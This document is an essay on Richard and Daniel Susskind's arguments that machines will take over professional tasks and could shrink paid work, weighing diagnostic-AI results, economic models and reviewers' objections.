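# Daniel and Richard Susskind on the shrinking set of tasks left to humans

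## Professional work as tasks, and why expertise can be automated

Richard Susskind and his son Daniel are British writers on technology and work. Richard has a background in law, has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) and law since the 1980s, and served as IT adviser to the Lord Chief Justice of England and Wales. Daniel is an economist who has taught at Oxford and King's College London. In *The Future of the Professions* (2015), written together, they argue that machines will take over much of the work of doctors, lawyers, teachers, accountants and other experts. Daniel extended the argument to the whole labour market in *A World Without Work* (2020), and Richard returned to it for general readers in *How to Think About AI* (2025).

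### Tasks instead of jobs

The Susskinds analyse work by the task, a single activity within a job, such as drafting a contract clause. Public debate usually asks whether a machine could do a lawyer's or a doctor's whole job. Susskind and Susskind (2018), in *The Future of the Professions*, a paper with the same title as their book, call this habit unhelpful because it leads people to expect a robot to arrive and take a professional's place. *The Economist* illustrated its review of the book with such a robot, wearing a lawyer's wig and a stethoscope, and named it "Professor Dr Robot QC". A lawyer who sees no such robot may well conclude that her job is safe.

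The Susskinds argue that technology changes the mix of tasks professionals do. Some tasks still need a professional, some pass to people with less training, and others no longer need a person. They therefore predict redeployment rather than mass unemployment in the medium run, and they describe 13 new roles, including knowledge engineer and process analyst. They are less sure that people with traditional training will adapt to these roles, or even recognise them as part of their work. Daniel calls the gradual takeover of tasks by machines "task encroachment", and he wrote his 2020 book about its effect on the total demand for labour.

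### The grand bargain

The Susskinds say that professions exist because nobody can know everything. People face problems of health, law, money and schooling that they cannot solve alone, so they turn to those with "practical expertise", the Susskinds' term for knowledge combined with experience, skill and know-how. In a "grand bargain", society gave each profession the right, often exclusive, to provide certain services. In return, the profession maintained its body of expertise and undertook to apply it reliably. ABA Journal's *The New Normal* says the bargain requires professionals to keep their expertise up to date, act honestly and put clients' interests first.

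The bargain suited the age of print, when a layman could own a law library and still need a lawyer to find the right page and apply it. The book divides history into four phases according to how people kept information: by word of mouth, in handwriting, in print, and now digitally. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, singled out the link between professions and information technology as the book's important advance. In his earlier work, Richard had scolded lawyers for faults that almost any slow-moving white-collar trade shared.

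The Susskinds bring six charges against the professions as they now stand:

- Most people cannot afford first-rate help, and many cannot afford any.
- Professionals keep to old methods where better ones exist.
- They leave clients dependent who could do more for themselves.
- They stand on weak moral ground when they keep useful knowledge scarce.
- The best experts reach only a lucky few, so the usual service falls well short of the best.
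- Outsiders cannot follow what professionals do. Sometimes the work really is difficult, but a visitor to a British court, with its wigs and oak panelling, might suspect some deliberate obscurity.

These charges supply a motive for change but not enough reason to expect it. SCL's *Book Review* (2015), published by the Society for Computers and Law when Richard Susskind was its president, was favourable. Its reviewer nevertheless remarked that Dickens could have endorsed the whole list of charges, and the professions are still here. England still had a divided legal profession forty-odd years after he studied law, and the clergy kept their livelihood for centuries after print gave everyone access to the texts they interpret. This evidence suggests that professions can survive long-standing failure, so the Susskinds' forecast must rest mainly on what technology now offers in their place.

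### Two futures, and the path from craft to online service

The Susskinds foresee two futures. In one, professionals use technology to do their traditional work more efficiently. In the other, capable systems take over the tasks, either running alone or operated by people quite unlike doctors and lawyers. The Susskinds expect both to happen in parallel for now and the second to dominate in the long run, but they give no date. The SCL reviewer wondered whether the two futures had already diverged, given how much work had passed to nurse-prescribers, paralegals and pharmacists.

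A service moves towards the more radical future in four steps. It begins as craft, with an expert who starts each case afresh. It becomes standardised when the expert works from checklists and templates, and systematised when software runs the procedure inside the firm. JP Morgan's COIN program, for example, scans commercial loan agreements in seconds, work that reportedly took lawyers about 360,000 hours. In the last step, which the Susskinds call externalisation, non-experts can use the expertise online, free or for a fee. Hughey (2016), in *‘Future of the Professions’ is excellent*, quotes the Susskinds' reply to the many professionals who doubt that their work could leave the craft stage: "much of what professionals do can indeed be expressed as standard process."

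Some of the tasks in preparing an ordinary tax return are easier to automate than others. The tasks include collecting the year's figures, sorting them into categories, computing the tax, deciding how to treat doubtful items, and answering any questions from the tax office. A traditional accountant does all of this from experience.

Tax computation has moved from the accountant's own working to a worksheet, then to office software, and finally to a website that the taxpayer uses alone. Sorting took the same route once somebody had turned the accountant's questions into a fixed questionnaire and a program could choose the next question from the last answer. Firms first collected the figures with a checklist posted to clients. Later their software imported bank records, and now an online return can draw in some of the figures before the taxpayer starts. Doubtful items are less automated. An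 online product can apply a rule on home offices after a few questions about a spare room, but a person still handles odd cases. In a dispute with the tax office, a firm can standardise the letters and track the deadlines with software, but the negotiation itself remains mostly craft.

Almost 48 million Americans were using online tax preparation by the time of the Susskinds' paper. But a list of tasks can miss part of what clients pay for, such as advice that an adviser can't give openly. The SCL reviewer reported that tax advisers had warned most of his friends with small businesses against some dodge, while also telling them how much it would save and how unlikely anyone was to spot it, and that the friends had taken the hint.

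The Susskinds describe six arrangements for sharing expertise once it has left the traditional firm, and a machine working alone is only one of them. Professionals may work through online platforms. Less expert people may do more with better tools, as when a nurse uses a diagnostic system. Engineers may build an expert's knowledge into software, as in tax programs. Patients may advise one another, as more than 600,000 do on the network PatientsLikeMe. Designers may build the rules into everyday systems, just as computer solitaire does not accept an illegal move. Bates (2016), in *Book review the future of the professions including teaching*, relates that the work of teaching divides among software designers, content curators and data scientists as well as teachers.

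Externalisation is the step that reviewers found hardest to believe. The reviewer for Prospect, a British magazine, pointed out that a law firm does not spend years building specialist knowledge in order to give it away, and thought the book needed a more sceptical account of how monopolies protect themselves. The reviewer also argued that one forecast for all professions is too coarse, because lawyers partly write the rules they work under, while doctors and architects cannot. SCL's reviewer expected expertise to pass from the professions to a few new gatekeepers. The Susskinds share that worry, and in their paper they name large technology companies as the likely gatekeepers and call the threat significant.

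### The claim that machines can do only routine tasks

Economists had a theory of where this movement should stop. Autor, Levy and Murnane argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) that computers replace workers in tasks that follow explicit rules but make workers more productive at non-routine problem-solving and complex communication.

Daniel Susskind (2021), in *Technological Unemployment*, credits the hypothesis with two innovations. Older models had labour and capital producing goods directly, so they could not explain why a computer helps one worker and harms another. Autor and his co-authors instead had people and machines perform tasks, which combine into goods. They then divided the tasks by whether a person can explain how she does them, calling those she can explain "routine", whether or not they are boring. Working out compound interest is routine because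 anyone who can do it can write down the steps. Recognising a friend's face is non-routine, although a small child can do it, because the knowledge is tacit (the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term) and nobody can put it into instructions. They reasoned that a machine could do routine tasks but not non-routine ones, because a programmer has to write instructions for it.

The hypothesis fitted the evidence at the time. In many countries, workers in the middle of the skill range were falling behind in pay and making up a smaller share of employment, while jobs at the top and bottom held up better. Middle-skill jobs consisted largely of routine tasks, while jobs at either end involved more non-routine ones.

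### The AI fallacy and the pragmatist revolution

Richard Susskind had once worked on the same assumption. In 1988 he and Phillip Capper, the leading expert on Britain's Latent Damage Act, released a program that showed users whether the Act applied to them and when their time to sue ran out. Its rules came from Capper's explanations. Nobody could have built a chess champion that way, because Garry Kasparov could offer a few tips about his play but would eventually have appealed to intuition and experience. IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997 without copying his reasoning. It could evaluate up to 330 million moves a second, while a great human player considers perhaps 100 in a whole turn.

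The Susskinds say their earlier view rested on the "AI fallacy", the belief that a machine must copy how experts think to match them. The distinction between routine and non-routine tasks depends on this belief. If a machine can reach the same result in a different way, an expert's inability to explain how she thinks does not protect her work from automation.

In *A World Without Work*, Daniel describes the same change across AI research and calls it the "pragmatist revolution". Early researchers, his "purists", tried to reproduce human reasoning or human rules, while pragmatists care only whether the machine performs the task. More processing power, more stored data and better algorithms now let their systems learn from examples without a person specifying the steps.

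This seems right as a reply to the 2003 hypothesis. It removes a general reason for thinking that machines can't do non-routine tasks, but leaves open whether a machine can do any particular one. The Susskinds' paper also relied on raw computing power, with a forecast that the average desktop computer would match the human brain's processing power by 2020. The argument about method is better without that comparison, because we can infer little from it about what a desktop computer can do.

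The Susskinds think "How could a machine ever exercise judgment?" is the wrong question, though professionals tend to defend judgement as something no machine could have. They ask instead what problem judgement solves, and answer that it deals with uncertainty. People consult an expert when the facts are unclear or when they do not know what kind of problem they have. The Susskinds therefore ask whether a machine can handle uncertainty better than a person. They think that in many cases it obviously can, because it can search far more past cases than anyone sees in a lifetime. Treating judgement as a way to handle uncertainty works well for a question of fact, such as which disease a patient has, but less well when a patient knows the facts and is unsure which treatment is worth its side effects.

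### Medical diagnosis as the test case

The Susskinds often return to diagnosis because it was among the tasks that had seemed too non-routine to automate. Their main example is a Stanford University system that judges from a photograph whether a patch of skin is cancerous. It looks for patterns in 129,450 past cases and performed as well as 21 leading dermatologists. Daniel Susskind reports that some of the training photographs contained a ruler. Doctors are more likely to measure a suspicious mark, so the system may partly have learned to detect rulers, though it still appeared to beat the doctors on new photographs. He concedes that such systems miss certain illnesses, but bases his argument on the trend toward more capable systems.

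A photograph is an easy test in one respect, because the machine has all the evidence from the start, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask next. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Science* on 22 October, reports on a system that works step by step, as a doctor does. The team had introduced the method in a preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The doctor or machine starts with a short summary and must request every further finding from a separate program, which holds the case file and reveals only what is asked for. Earlier medical systems typically took in all the symptoms and test results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’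 like a doctor* (2026).

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the figures:

| Cases | Microsoft's system | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex journal cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

A version tuned to save money still got 81% of the complex cases right, at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems.

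In the system, one language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another picks tests, a third argues against whatever the others favour, and the remaining two watch costs and check for inconsistencies. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese-language column, retells a case from the paper. A patient had suffered months of falls, weak legs and bruising, with bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 on its own ordered a series of tests for a nerve disorder and ended with a vague mixture of causes. The five-role version linked the gum problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with almost no fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and found scurvy.

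Ironically for the Susskinds, the better system imitates a panel of human doctors, including a colleague who objects, and the imitation evidently helped. Their argument still holds, because the AI fallacy is the belief that copying experts is the *only* way to match their performance, and the model acquired its medical knowledge by training on data, without a doctor dictating the rules.

The physicians in the simulation were generalists who worked alone, although hospitals would normally bring in specialists for cases this strange. The files already contained a doctor's written findings, so nobody had to notice a limp or coax a history out of a frightened patient. The exercise ended at the diagnosis, so it did not test treatment or its effect on patients. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, says that most studies in the field likewise rely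 on simulated vignettes and do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to the system, but has given no start date.

Other research from 2026 is mixed on whether machines handle uncertainty well. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a *Science* paper in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of tasks, including real emergency department cases. But M3 Global Research, a market-research company, describes a study in *JAMA Network Open* in which models tended to settle on a diagnosis too early when several were still possible. Microsoft's researchers saw the same fault in some cases when they ran GPT-5 and o3 without the panel, and they gave the objecting doctor the job of catching it.

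These results are enough to contradict the 2003 hypothesis, because machines now do the reasoning part of diagnosis, which no doctor can fully spell out. On these tests, they do it much better than generalists. The tests don't show whether a hospital could manage with fewer doctors, because diagnosis is only one of a doctor's many tasks.

### Trust, personal contact and what the book left out

The book devotes a chapter to objections. On trust, the Susskinds answer that people need to trust a professional because they cannot check the work themselves, and that what they want is a reliable result, which a well-tested system can also provide. On craft, personal contact and empathy, they accept that something may well be lost when a person no longer delivers the service, but argue that far more people would get help, and that for many of them the alternative is no help at all. They add that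 average professionals do not meet the standard of the best ones either, a point Jotwell's reviewer approved of. For breaking bad news, they suggest an algorithm that draws on a person's psychological and emotional profile, though they also foresee work for human "empathisers". The SCL reviewer thought that they confronted objections very fairly and found the pages on trust especially good.

Jennifer Miller, a public-policy scholar who reviewed the book for the LSE, granted that wider access probably outweighs any one of these losses. But she objected that the Susskinds weigh each loss separately against the whole gain, when they should weigh that gain against the loss of the professions altogether, which would include losing a route into stable, well-paid and interesting work.

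She also objected that the book expressly sets aside privacy, confidentiality, security and liability. She wrote that a country that moved its diagnostic expertise from many doctors to one system would be vulnerable to outages and covert tampering, and that a free advice service might make money by selling the emotional profiles it collects. This looks like the most damaging criticism in the reviews. Clients tell lawyers and doctors things they would tell nobody else because professionals have a duty of confidentiality and are answerable for their mistakes. Those duties are part of what society received under the grand bargain, so a comparison that leaves them out makes the replacement look better than it is.

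The *Prospect* reviewer found it easy to believe that computers will come to rival advanced professionals and that this would be good for welfare, but considered it unproven that it should happen merely because it can. The reviewer quotes the Susskinds' admission that people want someone "to have reflected, and perhaps agonised" over advice that matters to them. The Susskinds accept that there are moral limits, and ask whether anyone would be comfortable with a machine that passes life sentences or decides to turn off life support. They call for public debate without saying where those limits should lie.

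Jotwell's reviewer agreed that technology would displace lawyers in many settings but was "still waiting for conclusive examples". Richard Susskind's best-known success was predicting in the 1990s that lawyers would use email. The Law Society called him "dangerous" for this, according to infolaw's *The Future of the Professions*. The Jotwell reviewer considered email a minor change because it affected how lawyers write to clients but not the fundamentals of their work.

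Richard restated the case in *How to Think About AI* (2025) by contrasting process-thinkers, who ask how a system works and whether it really reasons, with outcome-thinkers, who ask what it delivers. He argues that professionals dwell on process while their clients care about outcomes. This is the AI fallacy from the client's point of view. It is also an old theme of his, and the SCL reviewer had already come across his line about Black & Decker selling holes, not drills. The legal scholar John Flood has objected to the neglect of the trusted adviser, who in a way does not deliver outcomes at all, but offers interpretations, makes unexpected connections and counsels clients from a wider view of the world than their own. If Flood is right, part of what clients pay for has no correct answer to score a machine against, so a test like Microsoft's cannot measure it.

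## How automation could leave too little paid work

Machines could take over most of what lawyers and doctors do today without putting them out of work. Cheaper advice might bring in more clients, and people might want new services that need a professional. In *A World Without Work*, Daniel Susskind says he thinks there will not be enough such work for everyone in this century.

### Why earlier fears of mass unemployment were wrong

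Susskind (2020) began an Oxford talk on the book with the horses that pulled much of the traffic in London and New York in the 1890s. Commentators foresaw streets buried in manure, but cars removed the problem, and by 1912 New York had more cars than horses. The economist Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate, drew a darker lesson from this story, which is usually told as a happy one. In the early 1980s he wrote that computers and robots would do to workers what cars and tractors had done to horses.

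People have long feared that machines would take their work. In 1812 the British Parliament made destroying certain textile machines a capital crime, and in 1940 *The New York Times* called technological unemployment an old argument. Yet Daniel Susskind finds little evidence that technology ever created large pools of permanently unemployed workers. Machines displaced people, but most of those people eventually found other work.

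He explains this with two opposing effects of technology. The "substituting force" lowers demand for human work when machines displace people from tasks, and the "complementing force" raises demand for human work at tasks that machines have not taken over. Past pessimists either ignored the complementing force or expected it to be the weaker of the two. Susskind (2025), in *The Economics of Work and Technology*, finds the mistake understandable, because displacement makes headlines while new demand is spread out and hard to see. He calls the period in which the complementing force has been stronger the "Age of Labour".

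At the end of the twentieth century, economists held that new technology benefits all workers, and skilled workers most. That view could not explain why the real wages of large groups of workers were falling. Susskind notes in his handbook chapter that, until recently, the core models in economics made it hard even to study the threat of technological unemployment.

### How the complementing force creates work

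Technology can help workers directly. In a 2017 TED talk, Daniel Susskind gives the examples of a taxi driver who uses satellite navigation to work on unfamiliar roads and an architect who uses software to design bigger, more complicated buildings.

Automation also helps displaced workers by making the economy larger. Caselli and Manning (2017) explain how in *Robot Arithmetic*. A firm replaces people with machines only if this lowers its costs. Lower costs tend to bring lower prices, so customers can buy what they bought before and have money left over. They spend it on other things, which creates jobs for the people who produce them, many in ordinary occupations. The British economy is more than a hundred times the size it was 300 years ago, which leaves a lot of room for displaced workers to find other jobs.

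Finally, the economy changes as it grows. People develop tastes for new goods, and new industries need new tasks done. Three hundred years ago most British people worked on farms, 150 years ago in factories, and today most work in offices.

Economists call overlooking all this the lump of labour fallacy. The name comes from the British economist David Schloss. In 1892 he described a worker who had begun to make washers by machine and felt guilty about taking work from his friends. Schloss replied that there was no fixed lump of work to share out, because washers would become cheaper, people would buy more of them, and the friends would have more to do.

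### The superiority assumption

Daniel Susskind accepts that the amount of work to be done grows, but he objects to the assumption, which people usually make without noticing, that the amount of work *for people* must therefore grow too. In the TED talk he says that "demand for tasks isn't demand for human labor." In the book he calls this assumption the "superiority assumption", the belief that people will be better placed than machines to do whatever tasks come into demand.

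Every way technology creates work for people depends on this assumption. Satellite navigation makes a taxi driver more productive only while a person drives the taxi. Once cars drive themselves, the same software makes the car more efficient but doesn't help the driver. A larger economy helps workers only if the extra spending goes to goods that people are best placed to produce. *A brave new workless world*, in strategy+business, reports Susskind's example of British farming, where output has risen almost fivefold in 150 years while employment has fallen. A changing economy helps workers only if people get the new tasks, and a firm that invents a new service today might use software to provide it from the start.

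The assumption is broader than the claim that people will keep non-routine tasks. Someone could accept that machines will do everything people now do at work, routine or not, and still expect people to find employment in tasks nobody has thought of yet. A long list of automated tasks does not refute that expectation. But the expectation still needs support, and the usual argument for it is that people have always found new work in the past.

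Susskind argues that people won't *necessarily* be best placed to do the new tasks, but this doesn't show that they won't be. People can also keep some tasks that machines do better, since the machines may be more valuable doing something else (the principle of comparative advantage).

Growth can also offset a large fall in labour's share of income. Suppose, in an example that is not Susskind's, that an economy produces 100 and workers receive 80% of it, or 80. Output then doubles to 200. If labour's share falls to 50%, workers receive 100, more than before. If it falls to 30%, they receive 60. At 40% they still receive 80, so labour's share could halve without any fall in total pay.

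### UnHerd's objections

A reviewer for the British website UnHerd praised the depth and clarity of the book's reasoning but rejected its conclusion. The reviewer once worked with a draughtsman who could draw a near-perfect circle freehand. A child's geometry set can do the same job, the reviewer argued, but the mind that drew the circle could go on to design a cathedral. The reviewer believed that creativity needs consciousness, so AI's success at games and pattern recognition is no reason to expect algorithms to do most other human work.

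Susskind would call this the AI fallacy, and the objection is partly out of date, because machines now do diagnostic reasoning that goes well beyond matching patterns in photographs. The reviewer is right that nobody has shown that an algorithm exists for almost every task, but Susskind's argument does not depend on that claim. The book pictures the economy as a pit of balls, blue for tasks that people do best and red for tasks that machines do best. Some blue balls remain at the end, but they are too few and too small to provide work for everyone.

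The example of the draughtsman also supports a better objection. If a ruler already turned a rare skill into a routine one, then machines have been taking over non-routine tasks for millennia, and demand for labour has still grown. The reviewer therefore looked for evidence that AI has made task encroachment faster than ever before, and found none. People still do their own ironing, and washing machines and central heating had changed the grandparents' lives more than any invention since.

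Susskind's argument doesn't strictly require encroachment to speed up. If machines also take the newly created tasks, the complementing force weakens however quickly or slowly that happens. But his claim is about this century, so he needs some idea of the pace. The reviewer acknowledged that the book offers a framework to test as evidence arrives, which seems a fair description of what it had achieved by 2020.

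### Frictional unemployment first, structural perhaps later

Susskind takes the term "technological unemployment" from John Maynard Keynes, who used it for job losses that come when we find ways to save labour faster than we find new uses for it. Keynes said little about why new uses might run short. Susskind (2026), in *Work, Out of Reach*, separates two forms of the problem. In frictional technological unemployment there are enough jobs, but people cannot or will not do them. In structural technological unemployment there are not enough jobs. (Textbooks usually use the words differently, and call a lasting mismatch between workers and vacancies structural.)

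He traces the frictional kind to three mismatches:

- **Skills.** People lack the training for the jobs on offer, and he thinks these gaps are growing and becoming harder to close.
- **Place.** The jobs are somewhere else. Early enthusiasts for the internet expected distance to stop mattering, but he argues that where people live matters more than ever when they look for work.
- **Identity.** People stay out of work to protect a certain idea of themselves. tutor2u's *A World Without Work* gives his example of manufacturing workers who are unwilling to take "pink-collar" jobs, meaning those held mostly by women.

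Susskind considers identity the least explored of the three and perhaps the most significant. It is also the hardest to see in official statistics, which do not count people as unemployed once they stop looking for work. A country could therefore have a low unemployment rate even if this problem were common.

Daniel Susskind said in February 2026 that frictional unemployment is likely to matter most for now and in the medium run. His opening lecture at Gresham College in London, in September 2025, was less about the number of lost jobs than about changes in the nature of work, according to Workplace Insight's *AI, automation anxiety and the future of work*. In *A World Without Work*, an April lecture with the same title as his book, Susskind (2026) looks further ahead. He calls structural unemployment possible but not inevitable, and expects a gradual "withering" of demand for human work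 rather than a sudden collapse. He mentions the claim by heads of technology companies that AI will outperform people at every economically useful task within five to ten years, but he doesn't adopt their date.

This is milder than his plain "no" in 2020, but the two are compatible. In 2020 he also expected that, over the next few decades, more and more people would be unable to contribute in the way they had hoped, rather than a sudden change.

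### A model in which wages fall to zero

Daniel Susskind had worked out a formal version of the argument before he wrote the book. *A Model of Technological Unemployment* (Susskind, 2017) opens with tasks that leading economists had said machines could not do. In 2003 the example was driving, and an early kind of driverless car appeared two years later. In 2013 it was taking orders in a restaurant, and that year two American chains announced 100,000 tablets for customers to order and pay on. In 2015 it was identifying a bird from a glimpse, and an app could soon do that too.

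In the model, firms make every good by combining two tasks. "Traditional" capital always does the first, and either a worker or "advanced" capital can do the second. Traditional capital cannot do a worker's task, but it makes that task more valuable. The second tasks range from simple to complex, and workers' advantage over advanced capital grows with complexity. Firms use whichever of the two is cheaper, so advanced capital does the tasks below a certain level of complexity and workers do those above it.

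Susskind also assumes that consumers spend equally on all goods, which makes the division of income easy to calculate. Let ψ be the share of each good's cost that goes to the contested task, and let *i* be the fraction of goods for which advanced capital does that task. Total income then divides as follows:

| Who receives it | Share of income |
|---|---|
| Owners of traditional capital | 1 − ψ |
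| Owners of advanced capital | ψ × *i* |
| Workers | ψ × (1 − *i*) |

The complementing force operates when traditional capital improves: output grows and the cut-off *i* doesn't change, so workers keep their share of a larger total. When advanced capital improves, *i* rises and the workers' share falls. If ψ is one half, for example, workers earn 25% of income when they do the contested task for half of all goods and 5% when they do it for a tenth.

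A smaller share need not mean lower pay, so Susskind needs a further argument to show that wages fall. In his model, savers build up advanced capital, which also becomes more productive at a constant rate. The stock of traditional capital is fixed, and workers never become more productive. At the cut-off, a worker and a machine cost a firm the same, so a worker cannot earn more than it would cost to have a machine do her task. In the long run the return on a machine settles at a constant level while each machine does more and more, so the machine's cost per task keeps falling and wages fall too. Goods don't become cheaper at the same rate, because they all need traditional capital too, and its owners can charge more and more for it. A day's pay therefore buys less and less. The economy settles only when advanced capital does every contested task and workers earn nothing.

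Susskind proves that this is the only possible resting point, but he relies on a computer simulation to show the path towards it, and he notes that the simulation's results do not hold for every choice of numbers. David Autor and Anna Salomons, whom he describes as defenders of the more optimistic tradition, recognised the argument's importance and wrote that labour has "no place left to hide" in his model.

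### New tasks for people, or for machines

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offer the best-known account of where workers might go as machines take over their tasks. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), automation makes labour cheaper, which gives firms a reason to invent new tasks that people do better than machines. Workers move from the old tasks into the new ones, and under some conditions labour's share of income holds steady.

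Daniel Susskind returned to Leontief's comparison of workers to horses in his reply to an earlier version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's paper. They had written that people differ from horses because people have a comparative advantage "in new and more complex tasks". Susskind asks why the same mechanism did not create new tasks for horses, which also became cheap when engines replaced them.

Unlike horses, people can learn new tasks, but so can the machines they now compete with. Acemoglu and Restrepo's optimistic result depends on people having the advantage in new tasks, which is the superiority assumption again. The assumption may be correct, and it fits the history of offices and factories well, but their model only shows what follows from it and is not independent evidence for it. Ray and Mookherjee (2021) make much the same point in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*.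 They write that labour can keep its share if technical progress favours people, but that a modeller has to assume this bias, and whether it exists is an empirical question.

### Why workers as a whole might still gain

Caselli and Manning come close to proving that Susskind's result cannot happen. They show that better technology raises the average real wage as long as investment goods, such as machines, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data suggest that investment goods have become relatively cheaper. At least one type of worker must gain in any case, and if people can move freely between occupations, every type gains.

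The proof relies on competition, a constant interest rate and constant returns to scale (twice the inputs give twice the output). Under those conditions, firms can always build more machines, and each new machine earns only what it adds. The rest of the gain has to go to the input nobody can produce more of, which in their models is labour.

Caselli and Manning acknowledge two exceptions. If robots needed some rare earth, its owners might take the gains instead of workers. The fixed stock of traditional capital plays the same role in Daniel Susskind's model, so wages there can fall while others grow rich. Holding that stock fixed is odd, since firms can build more offices and lorries, though the assumption would suit land better. The second exception is a robot identical to a person or better. Labour would then no longer be scarce and wages would fall to zero, but under perfect competition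 so would all prices. Caselli and Manning call this "total abundance", and admit that their method cannot describe the transition to it because it compares economies that have finished adjusting.

In Ray and Mookherjee's model, wages can grow without limit while labour's share of income goes to zero. This can happen without technical progress because a person can own any number of machines but has only one body to train. As savers accumulate machines, labour becomes scarcer and wages rise, which leads firms to automate one sector after another. The result requires that robots can make more robots cheaply enough without human help, that some households are patient savers, and that people do not shift their spending towards human-made goods as they get richer.

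Wages in their model depend on how well robots can replace the last few workers in each occupation. If robots are at least tolerable substitutes in every occupation, wages eventually stop rising. If there are always occupations in which robots are very poor substitutes, and retraining costs stay within bounds, every worker's wage grows indefinitely. Income from capital grows faster, however, so workers' share of total income keeps shrinking.

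The models differ on whether labour stays scarce. Caselli and Manning's main results assume that it does. Acemoglu and Restrepo keep it scarce with a supply of new tasks, and Ray and Mookherjee state how poor a substitute for labour robots must be for wages to keep rising. In Susskind's model, machines improve without limit at every contested task while people do not, so labour stops being scarce and the gains go to those who own the machines and the fixed stock of traditional capital. His model soundly demonstrates that technological unemployment is possible in a standard economic framework, but it can't show how likely that is, because the assumption that produces the result is itself in dispute.

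Recent theory has moved somewhat closer to his view. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the economy becomes fully automated in the long run when tasks are poor substitutes for one another. If automation stopped before then, capital would become so cheap relative to labour that firms would automate the next task as well.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) connects the loss of tasks to the loss of jobs. Its simplest case assumes that a job disappears only when machines can do all of its core tasks, and that each task is automated independently of the others. A job with ten core tasks then has a 35% chance of disappearing when 90% of tasks are automated, and a 90% chance when 99% are. Close to full automation, labour income and the number of jobs held by people shrink at the same rate. The calculation also assumes that firms don't merge what is left of several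 jobs into one, though they may well do so. Even so, employment could remain high until task encroachment was far advanced.

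## Paid work that might remain, and the evidence so far

In *What Will Remain for People to Do?* (2025), Daniel Susskind argues that some paid work would remain even if task encroachment ran its full course and machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. He calls such machines artificial general intelligence (AGI). He describes three limits to automation: machines may be more valuable doing something else, customers may want a person, and people may think it wrong to hand certain tasks to machines. He also finds a weakness in each limit.

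### Comparative advantage

Firms may still hire people for tasks that machines do better. Susskind notes that robots can fold laundry more productively than people, but a cleaner costs so much less that hardly anyone buys a robot. Even a machine that is better at everything cannot do everything at once, so its owner will use it where it earns most. Susskind asks us to imagine that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still play football, because he would lose an hour of a footballer's income for every hour he spent knitting. He has an absolute advantage in both activities but a comparative advantage only in football.

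An example with numbers, which is not Susskind's, shows what this means for pay.

| | Reports per hour | Meals per hour | Reports given up for each meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 2 | 4 | ½ |

The machine is better at both tasks, but the person should cook. In an hour she can make four meals, which saves the machine 4.8 minutes, enough time for it to write eight reports. She could have written only two reports in that hour.

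If the machine rents for $10 an hour, each meal it makes costs 20 cents, excluding ingredients, so nobody will pay her more than 80 cents for the four meals she can cook in an hour. If it rents for $500, each meal costs $10 and her hour is worth up to $40, though her skills are the same. The rent is high when machines are scarce relative to the work people want from them, and it falls as firms build more. Comparative advantage gives her something to do in either case, but her wage depends on how scarce the machines are.

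An hour's pay buys her four meals at either rent, because the price of a meal falls with her wage. The lower wage hurts when she pays for things that machines don't make cheaper, such as land to live on. In a country with a minimum wage, nobody could legally hire her for 80 cents, so she would be unemployed.

Daniel Susskind accepts this weakness in the first limit. The principle implies that leaving people idle is wasteful, but not that they will earn a living. In his 2017 model, people keep a comparative advantage in a shrinking set of tasks while their wages fall to zero. He finds the wider literature inconclusive and knows of no economic law that guarantees enough well-paid work.

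### Tasks that people want a person to do

The other two limits depend on the difference between a task's outcome and the process that produces it. Richard Susskind had complained that professionals dwell on process while their clients care about outcomes. His son Daniel looks for exceptions, where the customer also cares who or what did the work.

Some of the reasons people prefer human work are aesthetic. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling and also the fact that a human painted it. People buy hand-tailored suits and hand-brewed coffee for the same reason.

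Other reasons have to do with achievement, and Susskind's example is chess. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov put his hopes in "centaur" chess, in which a person and a machine team up to beat any machine playing alone. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself the game in a day and then beat the best existing chess program over a hundred games without a loss. It is no longer clear that a human partner adds anything. Yet chess between people has thrived, and in late 2022 *The New York Times* reported that the game had not been so popular since the world championship match of 1972. Spectators evidently wanted to see people test the limits of human ability, even though a machine could play better. The example weakens the idea that people will keep their jobs by working alongside machines, but it also shows that some human work can survive even when people do it no better than machines.

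Susskind is more careful about empathy, because he thinks professionals often assume that people need personal contact when they are merely used to it. Shoppers now use automated checkouts and taxpayers file their returns online, even though these systems aren't friendly, because they want to pay for their goods or settle their tax. But a dying patient may want somebody to understand her suffering, and then the contact is itself the service. Susskind distinguishes cognitive empathy, recognising what another person feels, from affective empathy, feeling it too. He says that machines often outperform people at the first but have made no progress on the second, and he expects none unless they become conscious in some sense.

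Susskind worries about this limit because tastes change. Few people would keep insisting on a human doctor if a machine became much better at diagnosis. People might even come to prefer a machine's work. Douglas Hofstadter wrote in 1979 that a program would have to wander the world and know grief and despair before it could compose great music. Susskind replies that listeners may one day be astonished by a system that draws on the whole of human experience, which no single composer could grasp.

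Even a lasting preference for human work may not support many jobs. Millions of people can watch the same few grandmasters, and very few players make a living from chess. Care is different because a nurse can sit with only one patient at a time. If this preference is to keep many people employed, demand for human empathy will probably have to support more jobs than demand for human art or sport.

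### Tasks that people think a person ought to do

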